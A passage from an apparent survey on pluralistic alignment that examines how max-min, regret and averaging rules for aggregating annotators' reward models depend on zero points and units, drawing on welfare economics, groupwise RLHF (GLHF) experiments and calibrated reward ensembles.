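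Other rules go wrong if we add 6 to all of type B's rewards in the example. Type B now values the responses at 6, 7 and 8 and makes exactly the same choices as before. Every average rises by 2.4, so response a still has the highest. But type A is now the worst-off type for b and c and ties with B for a, so the max-min choice moves from c, B's favourite, to a, A's favourite. Maximising the product of the two types' rewards, known as Nash social welfare, also gives a different choice, a instead of b.

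Any reward model fitted to comparisons has some zero point, so MaxMin-RLHF will always produce an answer. Without further information, though, which type counts as worst off depends partly on the convention used to set that zero. *MPO* shows that the max-min objective is equivalent to a weighted sum of rewards, with the weights chosen to minimize that sum. In the example, the arbitrary constant determines whether all the weight goes to type A or type B.

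Min-max regret avoids the problem because regret compares two rewards for the same annotator type, so the constants cancel. This is consistent with the proposition, which covers only rules that score a response from the types' rewards for that response alone. Shirali and colleagues note that the Borda count similarly falls outside the proposition because it also uses the rewards of other responses.

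Regret also shares a drawback with the Borda count, in that adding an irrelevant alternative can change the result. Suppose the original example also has a response d, which type A values at −12 and type B at 6. Type B's regret is now 6 for a, 5 for b and 4 for c. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret now produces c instead of b, although it never produces d. Response a still has the highest average reward.

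### Replies from fairness and social choice

Welfare economists have studied the general issue for decades. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), which applies their work to automated control, reviews results by Sen, Roberts, and d'Aspremont and Gevers showing that the available rules depend on which comparisons between people one accepts. If neither welfare levels nor welfare gains can be compared between people, very little is possible. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026) cites an impossibility result that no continuous rule then satisfies a short list of standard conditions. If both can be compared, a developer can meaningfully ask who is worst off.

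On this view, Proposition 3.1 shows that comparisons lack information max-min requires, not that protecting the worst-off type is a mistake. A developer could collect that information, for instance by asking annotators whether each response is acceptable on its own, and set every type's zero at the border of acceptability. Max-min would then have a definite meaning, as long as people mean roughly the same thing by "acceptable".

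The average also requires comparing utilities between people, because it needs a common unit. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) defines people's utilities as comparable exactly when one unit can express them all, and shows that each of the most widely studied ways of aggregating preferences under uncertainty amounts to adding utilities in some such unit. Choosing the average therefore also requires choosing a unit.

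The Bradley-Terry model supplies one possible unit for rewards, but the developer could instead rescale each type's rewards to run from 0 to 1. Type A would then value the three responses at 1, 0.75 and 0, and type B at 0, 0.5 and 1. The averages would be 0.60, 0.65 and 0.40, so b would replace a as the best response. Such rescaling is common in research on distortion. For example, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines distortion over normalised rewards. Regret also depends on the unit, because it compares the sizes of different types' losses.

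A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 also supports the average, without relying on the limits of comparison data. As Aouad and colleagues summarise it, social welfare must be a sum of individual utilities if individuals and society both follow the axioms of expected utility, society treats everyone alike, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is.

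Someone concerned about fairness can reject the assumption that society must follow the expected-utility axioms. If two people want opposite things equally strongly, those axioms make society indifferent between always favouring one of them and tossing a coin each time, and many people would find the coin fairer. Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't provide a way to put two people's utilities on the same scale. *Welfarist Control Design* notes that comparisons between people enter it through the weights.

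The proposition is therefore a strong objection to running max-min on reward models fitted to comparisons alone, but a weak objection to worst-case rules in general. A developer who has only comparisons and wants to protect minorities can use regret, though the result will depend on which responses are available and which types are listed.

### Guarantees for groups and calibrated ensembles

Serving observable groups differently is a compromise between personalising for each individual and using one policy for everyone. Brodkey and colleagues consider groups that a developer can identify from account information, such as age bands or levels of expertise. One person can belong to several groups, so if each group has its own policy, it is unclear which one that person should get. Training a separate policy for every combination of ten groups could require 1,024 policies.

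Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF) keeps a policy for each group and gives every user a weighted mixture of the policies for that user's groups. Each comparison updates every group the annotator belongs to. With enough data, no fixed policy has more than a small average advantage over the mixture among the members of any group. Every group therefore gets the same bound on distortion (the ratio of achievable to delivered utility) that Nash learning gives the whole population. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response and the policy is allowed to produce it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

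The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. With four responses, six groups and the experiments' limit on departures from the reference policy, the bound requires roughly 190,000 comparisons from a group to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that no fixed policy beats the mixture by more than 0.1. This margin is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. In practice, the method did well with far fewer comparisons.

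In the coffee experiment described earlier, Brodkey and colleagues had ratings from 3,369 people in six overlapping groups. The worst-served group's average distortion was 1.08 under GLHF, 1.12 when everyone got a coffee at random, and 1.28 under Nash learning. Learning one policy for the whole population had raised average utility but left several groups worse off than no training. In a second test, a language model played 16 personas and rated six answers to a question about why the sky is blue. The worst-served group's distortion was 1.07 under GLHF, 1.36 under Nash learning, and 1.74 under random choice. Random choice did badly partly because two of the six answers were wrong.

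These guarantees cover hidden types only to the extent that observable groups reveal them. If account information is unrelated to preferences, GLHF's worst-case bound is no better than that of a single policy. The experiments used fixed lists of four coffees and six answers, and did not train a language model. Distortion also needs a zero point, because it is a ratio that changes when the same amount is added to every utility. In the experiments, the zero point came from the rating scales, and comparisons alone would not have provided one.

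In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025) seek a set of reward functions that reproduces the division of opinion on every pair of responses, without using groups or annotator identifiers. If 70% of annotators prefer one response to the other, about 70% of the functions should too. They prove that a number of functions proportional to 1/ε is enough to keep the expected calibration error below ε, however many annotators there are. The reasoning is like that behind opinion polls, where a modest random sample represents a large population fairly well.

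A developer could train a policy for each reward function, then let users choose among the policies or pick one at random for each conversation. Either approach would preserve disagreement that a single reward function hides. But a set of reward functions can match a population on every pair of responses even if none of them describes a real person. In the earlier example, only full rankings of four responses can distinguish the two populations. Reward functions with the first population's rankings would match the second population on every pair, although nobody in the second population holds either ranking.
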